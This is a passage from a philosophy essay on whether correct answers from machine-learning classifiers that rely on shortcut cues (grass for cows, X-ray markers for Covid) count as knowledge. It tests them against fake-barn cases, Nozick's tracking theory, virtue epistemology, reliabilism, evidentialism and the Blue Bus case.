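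A defender of the rival reading could insist that the case depends on whether the silo would still have been there without the barn. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* turns a condition of this kind into a full account of knowledge, on which a true belief is knowledge if and only if the person holds it for reasons that would not have obtained if it had been false. In its main example, a boy called Jimmy sees a zebra at London Zoo and knows that it is one, since no other animal there would look like a zebra to him. At a zoo in Crimea he sees another zebra but doesn't know that it is one, because a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, is nearby and might have fooled him. His mother, a zoologist who can tell the two apart, knows at both zoos.

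The result for silos and grass depends on how we imagine the barn or the cow to be missing. If the farmer had never had a barn, he would not have built a silo, so Henry's reason passes, but if the barn had burned down last night, the silo would still be standing and the reason fails. A farmer who had never kept cows might have ploughed the pasture, whereas a cow that had just wandered out of the picture would have left the grass behind. Step 2 of the argument assumes that only the cow is removed. An editor can do that to a photograph, but the cow could also have been absent in other ways.

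### Kripke's red barn

Some shortcuts, such as the grass around a cow, are in the background, but others are features of the target itself. Saul Kripke's version of the barn story, in which only the real barns have a certain colour, shows why this difference matters. Kripke meant it as an objection to Robert Nozick's theory that knowledge tracks the truth. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick requires that a belief be sensitive, meaning that you would not hold it if it were false, and also that you would hold it in reasonably similar situations where it was true.

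Adams and Clarke's *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke* describes Peg, who is looking at a red barn in a place where people can fake barns of any colour but red. If there had been no red barn, she would not have believed there was one, so Nozick's theory implies that she knows there is a red barn. But if there had been no barn at all, she might have been looking at a white fake and believed it was a barn. The theory therefore seems to imply that she doesn't know there is a barn.

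This is hard to accept, because every red barn is a barn. Most philosophers accept some form of closure, the principle that a person who knows one thing and correctly deduces another from it knows that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* notes that many regard it as the default position. *The Gettier Literature* (2007), a handout for a university philosophy course, gives a version in which all the fakes are yellow, and reports the intuition that the driver either knows both things or knows neither.

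Adams and Clarke reply that Nozick judges beliefs relative to the method that produced them. Peg's method relies on the look of a red barn, which a white fake doesn't have. So she knows both that there is a red barn and that there is a barn. Adams and Clarke expect some readers to find a "red-barn method" contrived, and point out that even a stickleback has to detect a rival's red marking in the mating season.

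Suppose a classifier answers "barn" whenever there is a large red object by the road, in a district where only barns are red. This is a shortcut, because being red has nothing to do with being a barn. But the barn itself is red, so painting it out of the photograph also removes the red and changes the answer. Step 2 is therefore false of this classifier, which shows that relying on a shortcut is not enough for intervening luck. The cue must also be able to remain when the target is removed, as grass and left-right markers can.

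It also matters why only the real barns are red. In Peg's district nobody can fake a red barn, so her method could not easily have misled her. In the handout's version the fakes happen to be yellow. If their makers could as easily have used red paint, a driver who relies on colour is in much the same position as Henry. The barn produces the belief in the normal way, but a red façade could easily have stood there instead. So a coincidence in the surroundings can produce environmental luck without intervening luck.

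### Why the cow is on the grass

The main reply to the argument for intervening luck is the case of Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and believes it is in the basement. The bag's arrival did not help cause his belief, yet he knows where the bag is, because dropping a bag down a working chute is how it gets to the basement. So a person can know a fact that played no part in causing the belief, as long as the ground of the belief is connected to that fact in the right way.

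Grass is connected with cows because farmers put cows where there is grass. When the classifier answers "cow" because of the grass, the grass is also part of the reason the answer is true.

The comparison with Ernie is not exact, because a working chute delivers nearly every bag but most grass has no cow on it. Grass explains why a cow might be in a field, not why one is there now. In the home collection, photographers strengthen the link between grass and cows by choosing fields with cows in them. A roadside camera photographs every field, so only the weaker link remains, and most of the pictures have no cow. When a picture does have one, the cow is still there because of the grass. The link held but might easily have failed, so the luck is environmental by the test that separates the farmer from Henry.

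Cues with other origins give other results.

| Cue and target | Why they go together in training | A right answer in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Grass and cows | Farmers keep cows on pasture | Usually environmental luck, if look-alikes are common |
| Signs of old age and Covid | Age changes the chest and, in DeGrave's example, raises the risk | Environmental luck, if most elderly patients there are free of Covid |
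| Chest tube and collapsed lung | Doctors insert the tube to treat the lung | Environmental luck, if most tubes there have another purpose |
| Style of left-right marker and Covid | Developers took positive and negative images from different sources | Coincidence |

When the classifier relies on the marker, a right answer on an image from the two training sources is in one sense no coincidence. The developers' choice of sources explains both why the image carries the marker and why its label is "Covid", and new images from those sources will follow the same pattern. But a hospital chooses its markers for reasons unrelated to the disease. If the classifier answers "Covid" there because of a marker, and the patient does have Covid, nothing connects the answer to the disease.

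This is the best candidate for intervening luck among real shortcuts, and it resembles the stopped clock. But the clock once worked, whereas the marker never indicated the disease outside the developers' collection. A right answer based on the marker may therefore be more like one from William's coin, which never had any link with the truth. That fits Vandenburgh's view that the method itself depends on luck.

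Measures of how much a model relies on a shortcut do not reveal any of this. *Spurious Tool Use* describes a common measure, which groups cases by correct label and by whether the cue is present, then compares the model's error in its worst group with its average error. This gap could be the same for a classifier that uses grass and one that uses markers.

*Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) suggests another way to tell the kinds of luck apart, by checking whether the believer's reason is true. In one of Gettier's examples, Smith's reason is the false but well-supported belief that Jones owns a Ford, from which he infers a broader claim that happens to be true because of an unrelated fact. In the fake-barn case the reason is true but inadequate, while in ordinary barn country one might say it is both true and adequate. The farmer's case is like Smith's, since he reasons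 from the false belief that the animal he is looking at is a sheep.

By this standard the classifier belongs with Henry, because there really is grass in the photograph. But the standard may be too generous, because Henry's reason is also true when he sees the merchant's silo next to an unrelated barn, and he is still right by coincidence. One could reply that he wrongly assumes the silo belongs to a farm with a barn. It is hard to find a comparable false assumption in the classifier, even when the cow is on a football pitch, because nothing in its calculation represents why grass goes with cows.

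### Skill at barns and skill at grass

Another argument for separating the classifier from Henry starts from ability. Robust virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge is a true belief that a person achieves by using their cognitive abilities. Navarro (2015), in *No achievement beyond intention*, explains how this view handles the hidden sheep. Someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep has failed, and the hidden sheep then makes the belief true by luck. Henry correctly identified a barn, although he could easily have failed among the façades.

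Henry, then, is right because he is good at recognising barns, whereas the classifier is good only at recognising grass. That skill explains why it detects the grass but not why it is right about the cow. The classifier is closer to the archer whose arrow hits the target because of the wind.

Whether Henry is good at recognising barns depends on what he has to tell them apart from. García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, distinguishes the ability to tell barns from cows, tractors and silos from the ability to tell barns from all of these and façades. Henry has only the first ability. García Rodríguez compares him with Diego, an art student who can tell paintings by Velázquez from those by Goya and Murillo. This ability gets Diego a place on a postgraduate course, but he fails to get a job at the Prado because he can't tell Velázquez's paintings from those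 of minor artists in Velázquez's workshop. García Rodríguez concludes that Henry has limited knowledge, because he knows that he sees a barn rather than a tractor, but not that he sees a barn rather than a façade.

The grass classifier can tell cows on pasture from car parks, but this does not seem to be a limited ability of the same kind. Suppose that Diego had passed his exam only because all the Velázquez paintings in it had gilt frames. However high his mark, we would say that he could recognise gilt frames, not that he had a limited ability to recognise Velázquez. His actual ability is limited, but it does respond to how Velázquez painted. The classifier seems closer to the Diego who looks at the frames.

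Carter doubts that even Henry's success is a full achievement. An explanation of it must cover both why Henry has a true belief and why the belief he has is true. Carter illustrates the difference with Phil, a skilled golfer who hits a ball into the hole from 300 yards. Phil's skill explains why the ball flew straight and landed near the flag, but not why it went in, which was luck. Carter's principle is that a success is not primarily to a person's credit if they would have failed in most nearby possible worlds where their ability contributed exactly the same.

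The archer who happens to pick the one target without a force field fails this test. He deserves credit for hitting that target, but not for the shot he fired being a successful one, because he would have shot just as well at a protected target and missed. Likewise, Henry's eyesight explains why he has a belief about the barn, but not why that belief is true rather than false. Carter concludes that the kind of achievement that matters for knowledge is incompatible with environmental luck.

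If Carter is right, the argument from ability no longer separates Henry from the classifier, because Henry's skill doesn't explain the truth of his belief either. Carter's principle also gives a reason to deny the classifier credit in the hills but not at home, where the same skill at detecting grass would usually have led to a true verdict. The principle only sets out when credit is missing, so satisfying it is not enough for credit. But it depends on how close error is, as the fake-barn reading does, and not on whether the cow helped to produce the verdict.

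Navarro objects that Carter's result depends on how we describe the success. If we keep the archer's choice of target the same, he hits it in most nearby worlds. To settle which description counts, Navarro proposes that only intentional actions and their intended effects can be achievements. Cecile, for example, gives money to a collection for her nephew's school without knowing that it is for a new gym, which she would have refused to support. Helping the school is her achievement, but helping to build the gym is not. Similarly, Henry achieves what he was trying to do, which was to find out whether there was a barn in front of him. Picking out a barn in a district of fakes is not his achievement, because he didn't know he was attempting it. Navarro infers that Henry knows there is a barn, which many philosophers deny.

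Navarro's condition restores some force to the argument from ability. Henry himself was trying to find out whether there was a barn, but in the classifier's case it was the engineers who were trying to find cows. Training only adjusted the classifier until its outputs matched the labels, and detecting grass was a very good way to match them. Navarro's notion of intention is modest and might even cover a spider moving its legs, so it is not absurd to ask what a classifier aims at. But if it aims at anything, "matching the labels" describes that aim at least as well as "finding cows".

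Even so, the classifier's lack of skill at recognising cows does not show that its luck is intervening. Ernie cannot see his rubbish through the floors, yet he knows where it is. The argument from ability gives a reason to deny the classifier credit for being right about the cow, but whether it was right by coincidence depends on why the cow was on the grass.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

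Experiments with language models may provide another example of intervening luck. Chacón Sartori tested whether a model that acts successfully can also explain why its actions work, using mainly Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received measurements of a system's performance, proposed an explanation of what was limiting it, chose a change, and received new measurements.

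One set of experiments involved making ten small programs run faster. The model could choose from 12 changes to how a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, treats the program's loops. It could observe only rough indicators of what the processor was doing. The other set involved training a small image classifier. The model could choose from 24 changes to the training settings and observe the classifier's error directly.

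| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the image classifier | 60% | 90% |

If both percentages for the first task cover the same attempts, at least 31% of attempts (72 − 41) combined a successful change with an explanation that did not match. The model tried to speed up a program by reducing cache misses. The program ran about 1.3% faster at best, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. Chacón Sartori suggests that unmeasured effects probably caused the speed-up. The opposite failure occurred in the classifier-training task, where the model correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable but its remedy made things worse.

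Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in these figures at 10 to 15 points, because an explanation can match the measurements by chance, or be correct but have an effect too small to show up. In a separate test of how much past feedback the model should see, the average success rate for changes was at most 33.3%, so the 72% may depend heavily on the set-up.

Chacón Sartori calls the successes with wrong explanations epistemic luck. The comparison with Gettier's cases works if the model chose the change because of its explanation. In that case, the model's reason was false, because the change did not reduce cache misses, and something else made the program faster, just as the hidden sheep made the farmer's belief true.

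But Chacón Sartori also argues that the model's actions do not rest on its explanations. On this account, the model recommends such changes because its training text contains decades of programmers' advice, much of it sound. If so, the recommendation came from good advice, and the program's running faster need not have been luck, even though the explanation was wrong.

One result favours this second account. When the researcher switched the models to longer reasoning modes, the share of cases in which the model's action did not match its explanation fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs did not run faster. If the changes had depended on the explanations, better explanations should have led to better changes. A more direct test would alter the explanation and check whether the model still chose the same change, just as painting out the cow showed what the grass classifier was using.

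## The objection that shortcut answers lack justification

The fake-barn reading and its rival disagree about where the luck lies, but both assume that the classifier's answer was otherwise justified. A critic can reject that assumption. Smith, the farmer and Henry all had good grounds for their beliefs, whereas William had only his coin. We can explain why William didn't know without a theory of luck, because he had no good reason to be convinced. If grass is no ground for answering "cow", the classifier is in William's position.

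The argument has two premises:

1. Intervening luck and environmental luck both keep a belief from being knowledge even though it is justified.
2. An answer that rests on a shortcut is not justified.
3. So a right answer that rests on a shortcut involves neither kind of luck. It falls short of knowledge because it lacks justification.

Anyone who wants to keep the comparison with Henry has to reject one of the premises. Whether the second premise is true depends on what justification is.

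### A face network with 95% accuracy

Nobody seems to have used this argument against the fake-barn reading, but Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, comes close to the second premise. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used over 1,850 ID photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán holds that, however accurate the network was, they had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of facial traits.

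The test with random labels shows only that the photographs of the two groups differed in some consistent way, which may have had nothing to do with crime. The grass classifier would pass the same test, since it could not learn random labels either.

Durán gives two reasons not to treat accuracy as justification. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully, and a model can predict well while getting its subject wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy did with the planets. Both reasons seem to apply to the grass classifier, whose 97% accuracy is slightly higher than the face network's.

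But the faces are a persuasive example partly because we have no good reason to expect crime to show in a face, whereas we have a very good reason to expect cows on grass. Durán's verdict therefore applies more easily to a Covid classifier that relies on left-right markers than to a cow classifier that relies on pasture.

### Which process has to be reliable?

On process reliabilism, the second premise looks false at home, where 49 of every 51 "cow" answers are right, but this depends on how we describe the process. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, use the example of a woman who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they are neither reliable nor unreliable. Only a type of process can be reliable, and these events belong to countless types. She is forming a belief by sight,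 which is fairly reliable. She is also judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable. And she is judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable because most solid obstructions, unlike her window, are opaque.

The same problem arises for the classifier, using the earlier figures for the test set and the roadside set.

| Description of the process | "Cow" answers that are right |
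|---|---|
| Grass rule on home photographs that show a cow | 49 of 49 (100%) |
| Grass rule on home photographs | 49 of 51 (96%) |
| Grass rule on an equal mix of home and hill photographs | 59 of 151 (39%) |
| Grass rule on hill photographs | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The answer about the brown cow on the Alpine pasture fits the first three descriptions, so it is justified under two of them and unjustified under the other. The 39% also depends on the mix of photographs, and would approach 96% with more home photographs or 10% with more hill photographs.

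We should reject the first description because it picks out only the successes. If we allowed such descriptions, William would also be justified, because he uses the method "believing in tails on tosses that land tails".

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for choosing a description. The choice must follow from a general principle rather than from the verdict we want in each case, it must lead to sensible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and it must not covertly rely on an assessment of the believer's evidence. They look for such a principle in common sense, science and the context of the judgment, and call the prospects "worse than bleak".

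The classifier's process is easier to identify than a person's, because we know exactly what the classifier does. It answers "cow" if there is grass, and it seems fair to treat that rule as the process. Someone could also describe the classifier more broadly, as a trained network classifying an image, which usually works well, or as a program guessing the object from the background, which often doesn't.

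We still have to decide which situations count towards the rule's reliability. Conee and Feldman adopt William Alston's suggestion that a type of process is reliable if it would mostly produce truths over a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter". For people, that means roughly ordinary life, but for a classifier it depends on what its owners use it for. If they use it only to sort a farming magazine's picture archive, its answer about the Alpine cow is justified. The same answer to the same photograph may no longer be justified if they sell the classifier to a firm that puts cameras on cars, even though the calculation is the same.

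Stefan Buijsman has proposed a narrower range. As Grote and colleagues summarise it, a process needs to be reliable only for inputs similar to the actual one, as long as the range is large enough that the process's success isn't accidental. Whether the grass rule is reliable for the Alpine photograph then depends on what counts as similar. The rule does well on other photographs from the archive but fails on the same pasture with the cow painted out, and both are similar to the original in some sense.

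The fake-barn reading is harder to defend for photographs from the hills than for photographs from home. It requires a right answer in the hills to be justified but not knowledge, like Henry's belief. But apart from cheats like the first, only the last two descriptions in the table fit a photograph from the hills, and the rule is unreliable on both. Henry's way of recognising barns is still reliable over the country as a whole, even while he is among the façades. A reliabilist who measures reliability over a wide range of situations can therefore say that Henry is justified and the classifier isn't. This seems to be the best case for the objection.

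One reply is to judge a process's reliability by the conditions in which it was formed. The classifier learned the grass rule from home photographs, where the rule works, so the rule would still count as reliable in the hills, just as Henry's eyesight counts as reliable in a strange district. But this reply is too generous on its own. A Covid classifier also learned the marker rule from images where it worked, so its answers would be justified at every hospital. To avoid that, the reliabilist has to require that the rule's success in training was no accident. The link between cows and grass meets that requirement far better than the link between markers and Covid.

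### Computational reliabilism

Durán, who denies that the face network justified anything, is also a reliabilist. He holds a theory called computational reliabilism, which grew out of work on computer simulations. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, give its basic claim that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. They think the same is true of beliefs that result from reliable machine learning models.

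What sets the theory apart is its account of how we can tell that a program is reliable. Durán calls the signs "reliability indicators" and sorts them into types:

- technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and tolerance of changes in the data;
- scientific practice, meaning whether the developers built the concepts and theories of the field into the program;
- social scrutiny, such as debate, replication and clinical trials.

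The face network had only the first, because nothing in it represented what crime is or why people commit it. So Durán can deny that its answers were justified and still be a reliabilist.

This position faces a dilemma. If the network's accuracy would have collapsed on a broader set of faces, ordinary reliabilism already explains why its answers were unjustified, and the other indicators serve only as warnings. If its accuracy would have held up everywhere, the network was reliable in the sense of usually being right, and Durán needs something besides reliability to explain what was wrong. Similarly, an engineer who knows that 96% of the grass classifier's answers at home are right, but refuses to call them justified, is asking for more than reliability.

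Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, distinguishes inadequate indicators from incorrect ones. A face-recognition program built on passport photographs is reliable until people wear surgical masks. Its indicators are inadequate because they hold only in some conditions, and Durán proposes making them conditional on the context. The indicators for the face network that sorted criminals were incorrect because accuracy was the wrong indicator to use. Durán's theory does not seem to settle whether the grass classifier is like the passport program, in which case its answers are justified at home but not in the hills, or like the criminal-face network, in which case they are justified nowhere.

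The same paper discusses luck mainly in connection with wrong answers. In reply to Paul Humphreys's worry about rare but absurd mistakes, Durán argues that a random fault may be only "epistemic bad luck", and proposes running the program again. If the same mistake recurs, it is systematic. The grass classifier's mistake is systematic, since it gives the same wrong answer about an empty pasture every time. Durán also says that an accurate output is not an error even if it is accurate by sheer luck, and that from a reliabilist standpoint it is largely irrelevant whether a faulty process produced it. The theory therefore barely addresses the kind of case at issue here, in which the answer is right and the cue is wrong.

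Other critics think computational reliabilism takes too much for granted. Its social indicators depend on a well-ordered field in which experts know how far to rely on a program, but, as Grote and colleagues point out, machine learning often upsets those norms. They suggest that the theory may require the understanding of models it is supposed to provide. Buijsman and Durán concede that the theory does not determine how the indicators fit together or over what range of cases a model is reliable. Their examples include a network that replaced part of a climate model and could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4 kelvin. They also report John Symons and Ramón Alvarado's stricter view that trust in a simulation has to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory.

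Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a model's reliability is enough to justify believing its outputs. They compare a trained network with an expert bird-watcher, who is justified in naming a bird at a glance without being able to explain how. But they think a decision that affects someone's life needs moral justification too. A prisoner whose release depends on a risk score should be able to contest the score and hold somebody accountable for it, and the score's reliability doesn't provide either of these.

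This distinction may explain some of the force of Durán's example. Calling a person a criminal because of their face wrongs that person, even if the guess is correct, whereas identifying a cow by the grass around it wrongs no one. The feeling that the face network's answers are indefensible may therefore have less to do with knowledge than it seems.

Smart and colleagues also describe a shortcut in nature, though they don't call it one. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Crude oil polarises light far more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of it and get stuck. Smart and colleagues offer this as an example of a justified false belief. If the dragonfly's belief about the oil is justified, so is its belief about a pond, because both rest on the same cue. On their view, the second premise is therefore false for at least some shortcuts.

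### Blurred photographs and Mr Truetemp

Evidentialism, the main rival to reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Suppose Vera sorts a farming archive using thumbnails so blurred that she can make out only colours. After checking several hundred against the originals, she learns that the green ones nearly always show cows, so she labels green thumbnails "cow". Her labels seem justified. If somebody adds a batch of thumbnails from the hills without telling her, her evidence is the same as before, so her "cow" labels in that batch are still justified, though most of them are wrong. When she is right about one of these, her position is much like Henry's.

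So evidentialism can support the fake-barn reading where process reliabilism has most trouble with it.

One difference between Vera and the classifier is that Vera could say why she trusts the colour green, whereas the classifier keeps only a set of adjusted numbers from its training. If justification requires being able to give such a reason, the classifier is never justified. But neither is a classifier that responds to the animal's shape, so the objection isn't specific to shortcuts.

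The other difference is that Vera's thumbnails were blurred, while the classifier received sharp photographs with the cow in the middle of the frame. If Vera had been given the sharp originals and looked only at the grass, she would have been careless. Her evidence would have included an excellent reason to answer "cow", but she would have relied on a weaker one. Epistemologists distinguish having good evidence for a belief from holding the belief because of that evidence. Her belief could still have been justified if the weaker reason was good enough by itself. In the archive it probably was, since green goes with cows about 96% of the time.

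Some philosophers think a reliable process is not enough for knowledge if the believer has no grasp of its reliability. Keith Lehrer argues for this with the imaginary case of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has implanted a tiny, very accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him, together with a device that makes him think of whatever temperature the thermometer measures. He believes that it is 104 degrees, and it is. He never checks these thoughts and has no idea where they come from. Lehrer concludes that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, although the process that produces his beliefs is highly reliable.

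Philosophers who require an ability say instead that Mr Truetemp is right because of the surgeon's skill, not any ability of his own. This explanation doesn't carry over neatly to the classifier. The implant is foreign to a man who already had other ways of forming beliefs, whereas the classifier couldn't recognise anything before training gave it the grass rule. If its success isn't its own, the same is true of any trained classifier.

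Mr Truetemp is also better off than the classifier in one way, because his thoughts change when the temperature does. A closer match would be a man whose implant contains only a calendar and makes him think of the average temperature for the date. He would usually be about right in a city with steady weather, but he would be badly wrong if he moved to another climate, and he would miss a heatwave anywhere. It seems natural to deny that he can tell the temperature at all. Whether his beliefs are justified is less obvious, since people who look up the average in a travel guide are surely justified in expecting roughly that temperature. But they know they are relying on an average, and he doesn't.

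### Luck without a justification condition

The first premise says that both kinds of luck affect only justified beliefs. This is true of Gettier's cases by design. Henry's case need not work this way. Goldman used it to introduce an analysis of perceptual knowledge that contains no separate condition of justification. Somewhat simplified, a person knows by perception that an object has a property if and only if:

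- the object has the property;
- the object, seen in those conditions, causes an experience;
- the experience causes the person to believe that the object has the property;
- there is no relevant perceptual equivalent in which the object lacks the property;
- the person's tendency to form that belief from that experience has an appropriate genesis.

Among the façades, Henry meets every condition except the fourth. The same is true of the classifier in the hills if we again treat the whole photograph as the object and if learning from photographs of real cows counts as an appropriate genesis. So we can describe the classifier's failure exactly as Goldman describes Henry's without deciding whether either belief was justified. This description still doesn't fit William, because he had no experience of how the coin he tossed would land.

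Goldman left out justification on purpose. He was opposing what he called the Cartesian view, on which knowledge of the outside world has to rest on beliefs that need no support from anything else, such as beliefs about one's own mind. He thought no one had managed to base knowledge of the outside world on such beliefs, or would. In his view, knowledge begins with telling things apart, as an animal tells predators from prey.

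The critic could reply that Goldman still needs a justification requirement in some form, since something has to separate Henry from a man who guesses. Goldman anticipates this and allows us to call the right kind of causation "justification", provided we don't confuse it with the Cartesian kind. But a belief has the right kind of causation only if there are no relevant situations in which the same process would have led to a false belief. There are such situations among the façades, so Henry's belief is unjustified in this sense too. Lacking justification and being right by environmental luck would then be the same failing, and the argument could not use one to rule out the other.

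This defence is weakest in treating the whole photograph as the object. If the object is the cow, the classifier hardly perceives it in the sense Goldman needs, because the part of its internal state that produced the answer came from the grass. Someone who sees only the pasture and says "cow" isn't seeing a cow and judging it to be one. The classifier's job is to label photographs, which is a reason to treat the photograph as the object, but a critic could reasonably insist that the object is the cow.

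### The Blue Bus and luck in the process

Vandenburgh accepts part of the objection and claims that beliefs based on a reliable shortcut may be justified without being knowledge, because the luck comes from the process and not from the surroundings.

Vandenburgh makes this point by comparison with the Blue Bus case. A court that blamed the company for every bus crash, because it runs 80% of the city's buses, would be right about 80% of the time, so a reliabilist may have to accept that the court's beliefs are justified. But the court doesn't know that a Blue Bus caused any particular crash, since another company's bus could easily have caused it. Vandenburgh says the court should look for further evidence, such as an eyewitness, and shouldn't punish the company based on its market share.

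If that is right, the critic's conclusion can be true even though the second premise is false. A shortcut answer would be justified, but it would be lucky in a different way from both Henry's belief and the farmer's.

Vandenburgh uses rare diseases to support the comparison. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never diagnoses it is correct for 98% of patients, whatever their X-rays show. Engineers train models to be accurate, and sometimes the background statistics make accuracy easy to achieve.

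But the grass classifier at home differs from both the court and this model. The company's share of the buses would be 80% whether or not one of its buses had caused the crash, and the model gives the same answer for the healthy and the ill, so neither is evidence about the individual case. At home, grass appears in 49 of every 50 photographs with a cow and in 2 of every 50 without one. Grass is therefore about 25 times as common when there is a cow, which makes it strong evidence about the individual photograph.

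The comparison fits much better in the hills. Every photograph in the roadside set shows grass, so the grass no longer helps the classifier tell photographs with cows from those without. The classifier answers "cow" a hundred times and is right ten times, like a court that blames a company with 10% of the buses. But Henry is in a similar position, because the look of a barn doesn't help him tell barns from façades. It still helps him tell barns from tractors, just as grass would still help the classifier tell pastures from car parks if the hills had any car parks. So this way of measuring evidence doesn't separate the classifier from Henry either.

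The court's reluctance to punish the company may also be misleading. As with the face network, it could be unfair to hold someone liable on statistics alone, even where believing the statistics is reasonable. Vandenburgh also argues that the court should keep inquiring. This reason doesn't depend on fairness and seems stronger. Vandenburgh connects it with the principle that we should believe only what we know. If we accept that principle, we shouldn't hold a belief that is justified but not known, and "justified" means little more than that the process that produced the belief is usually right.

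The most general reply to Vandenburgh is that all perception relies on statistical regularities. Goldman notes that when we see a dog, the light comes from its surface, and something that isn't a dog could have the same surface on one side. We rely on the fact that things that look like dogs nearly always are dogs. In ordinary country, Henry likewise relies on barn fronts nearly always having barns behind them. If relying on such a regularity were enough to make luck part of the process, nobody would know anything by sight.

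Vandenburgh could answer that the dog produces the look of a dog, whereas a company's market share doesn't produce a crash. This is a real difference, and Vandenburgh claims only that the Blue Bus case is a good analogy for some machine learning models. But the difference doesn't make grass, as a cue for cows, comparable to market share, because the pasture is part of the reason the cow is there. The left-right markers fit the analogy better, since a new hospital's markers look the same whether or not the patient has Covid.

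## Whose belief is at issue: the model, its user or its tester

When a hospital uses a classifier, several parties can be right about the same patient. Suppose a hospital relies on Vandenburgh's Covid detector, which did very well in testing and goes by the space above a patient's shoulders. For simplicity, suppose also that this space alone determines the output, and that at this hospital it depends only on which technician is on duty. A patient, Rosa, has an X-ray, the detector outputs "Covid", and she does have Covid.

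The detector gives the right answer, and Dr Lind reads it and believes it. Some months earlier, an engineer tested the detector and concluded that it works. The answer, Dr Lind's belief and the engineer's conclusion have different grounds, so luck may play a different part in each.

### The detector as believer or instrument

If the detector is the believer, it is right about Rosa by coincidence, because the framing has no connection with her illness. But this assumes that some state of the detector is a belief, and that the belief is about Covid.

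*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model. The state must be accurate where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, fit with the model's related states, work the same way across many subjects, and guide what the model does. The detector's internal score meets these requirements almost trivially, because it is accurate on the test set, determines the output, and covers only one subject. A thermostat would meet them about as well, so meeting them is little evidence of belief in a device that answers only one question.

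It is also unclear what the score is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to machine learning models a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs when you see a dog, but also when you see a horse in bad light. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about both dogs and badly lit horses, and you are never mistaken. The detector raises the same problem, because in training its score rose with Covid, with the framing, and with the collection the image came from. If the score is about the framing, it is right about Rosa's X-ray without any luck, but it is not a belief about Covid.

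One influential answer is that a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating. In older versions of this theory, the function comes from evolution, which leaves out machines. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which the function can also come from learning or design, and the way the rest of the system uses the state matters too. By that standard the score seems to be about Covid, since the engineers designed it to detect Covid and the hospital treats it as a diagnosis. But the score succeeded in training because of the framing, so the theory also gives some support to the view that the score is about the framing.

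Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask the same question about an imaginary program that gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a credit score of 550. The program's calculations don't explain why the score is about credit, because the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films from different training data. They look outside the program for the answer, starting from the idea that its history determines what its outputs mean. If they are right, the detector's output is about Covid because its training labels were, and its answer about Rosa is true by coincidence.

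If the detector is instead only an instrument and believes nothing, it can't have knowledge or justification, but we can still ask whether its reading was connected to the fact. In *Dreams and Skeptics*, Sosa (2005) applies safety to test results and indicator readings as well as to beliefs. A reading is safe if it would have occurred only if it were true. The reading for Rosa wasn't safe, because the same technician would have framed a healthy patient in the same way. Sosa also calls a performance apt if it succeeds through competence, and Chacón Sartori uses this idea to describe language models whose outputs are accurate but not apt. That description doesn't require the model to have beliefs either.

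Some philosophers compare AI systems with people who tell us things. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but consider whether a speaker is sincere and in a position to know. On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests treating them as if they were testifiers where the resemblance is useful. This may help with chatbots, but it adds little for a detector with two possible outputs. In the hospital's case, the engineer is the one who testifies.

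### The doctor's false assumption

Dr Lind has never seen how the detector works, but she knows its test score. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, reports Sosa's view that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has a good reason to assume that it is, such as having seen it work or heard about it from others. The test score gives Dr Lind such a reason, but the detector isn't reliable at her hospital.

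Dr Lind is in much the same position as someone who reads a stopped clock, which suggests that the luck is intervening. Trusting well-tested instruments is a good way to reach a diagnosis, but this one has no connection with the fact. Vandenburgh locates the luck in the process, not the surroundings, but for Dr Lind the detector is as much a part of the surroundings as the clock is for a passer-by. It seems fairer to say that Dr Lind used a good method that happened to fail, while the detector never had one.

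Dr Lind may also assume, wrongly, that the detector looks at the lungs. If she would not have trusted it without that assumption, she is like the farmer who reasons from the false belief that the animal in front of him is a sheep. If she has never thought about how the detector works and relies only on the score, her belief does not depend on that assumption.

People can learn from instruments they don't understand. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their telescopes magnified, and that scientists long relied on mercury thermometers because they had observed that mercury expands with temperature. Duede doesn't think the same reasoning extends to deep learning. A physical process connects the mercury with the temperature, and it works consistently within limits that people can discover. A network's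 output depends on a rule it has learned, and nobody knows where that rule stops working. So a doctor who relies on the score alone still has to assume that the rule works at her hospital, and in Dr Lind's case that assumption is false too.

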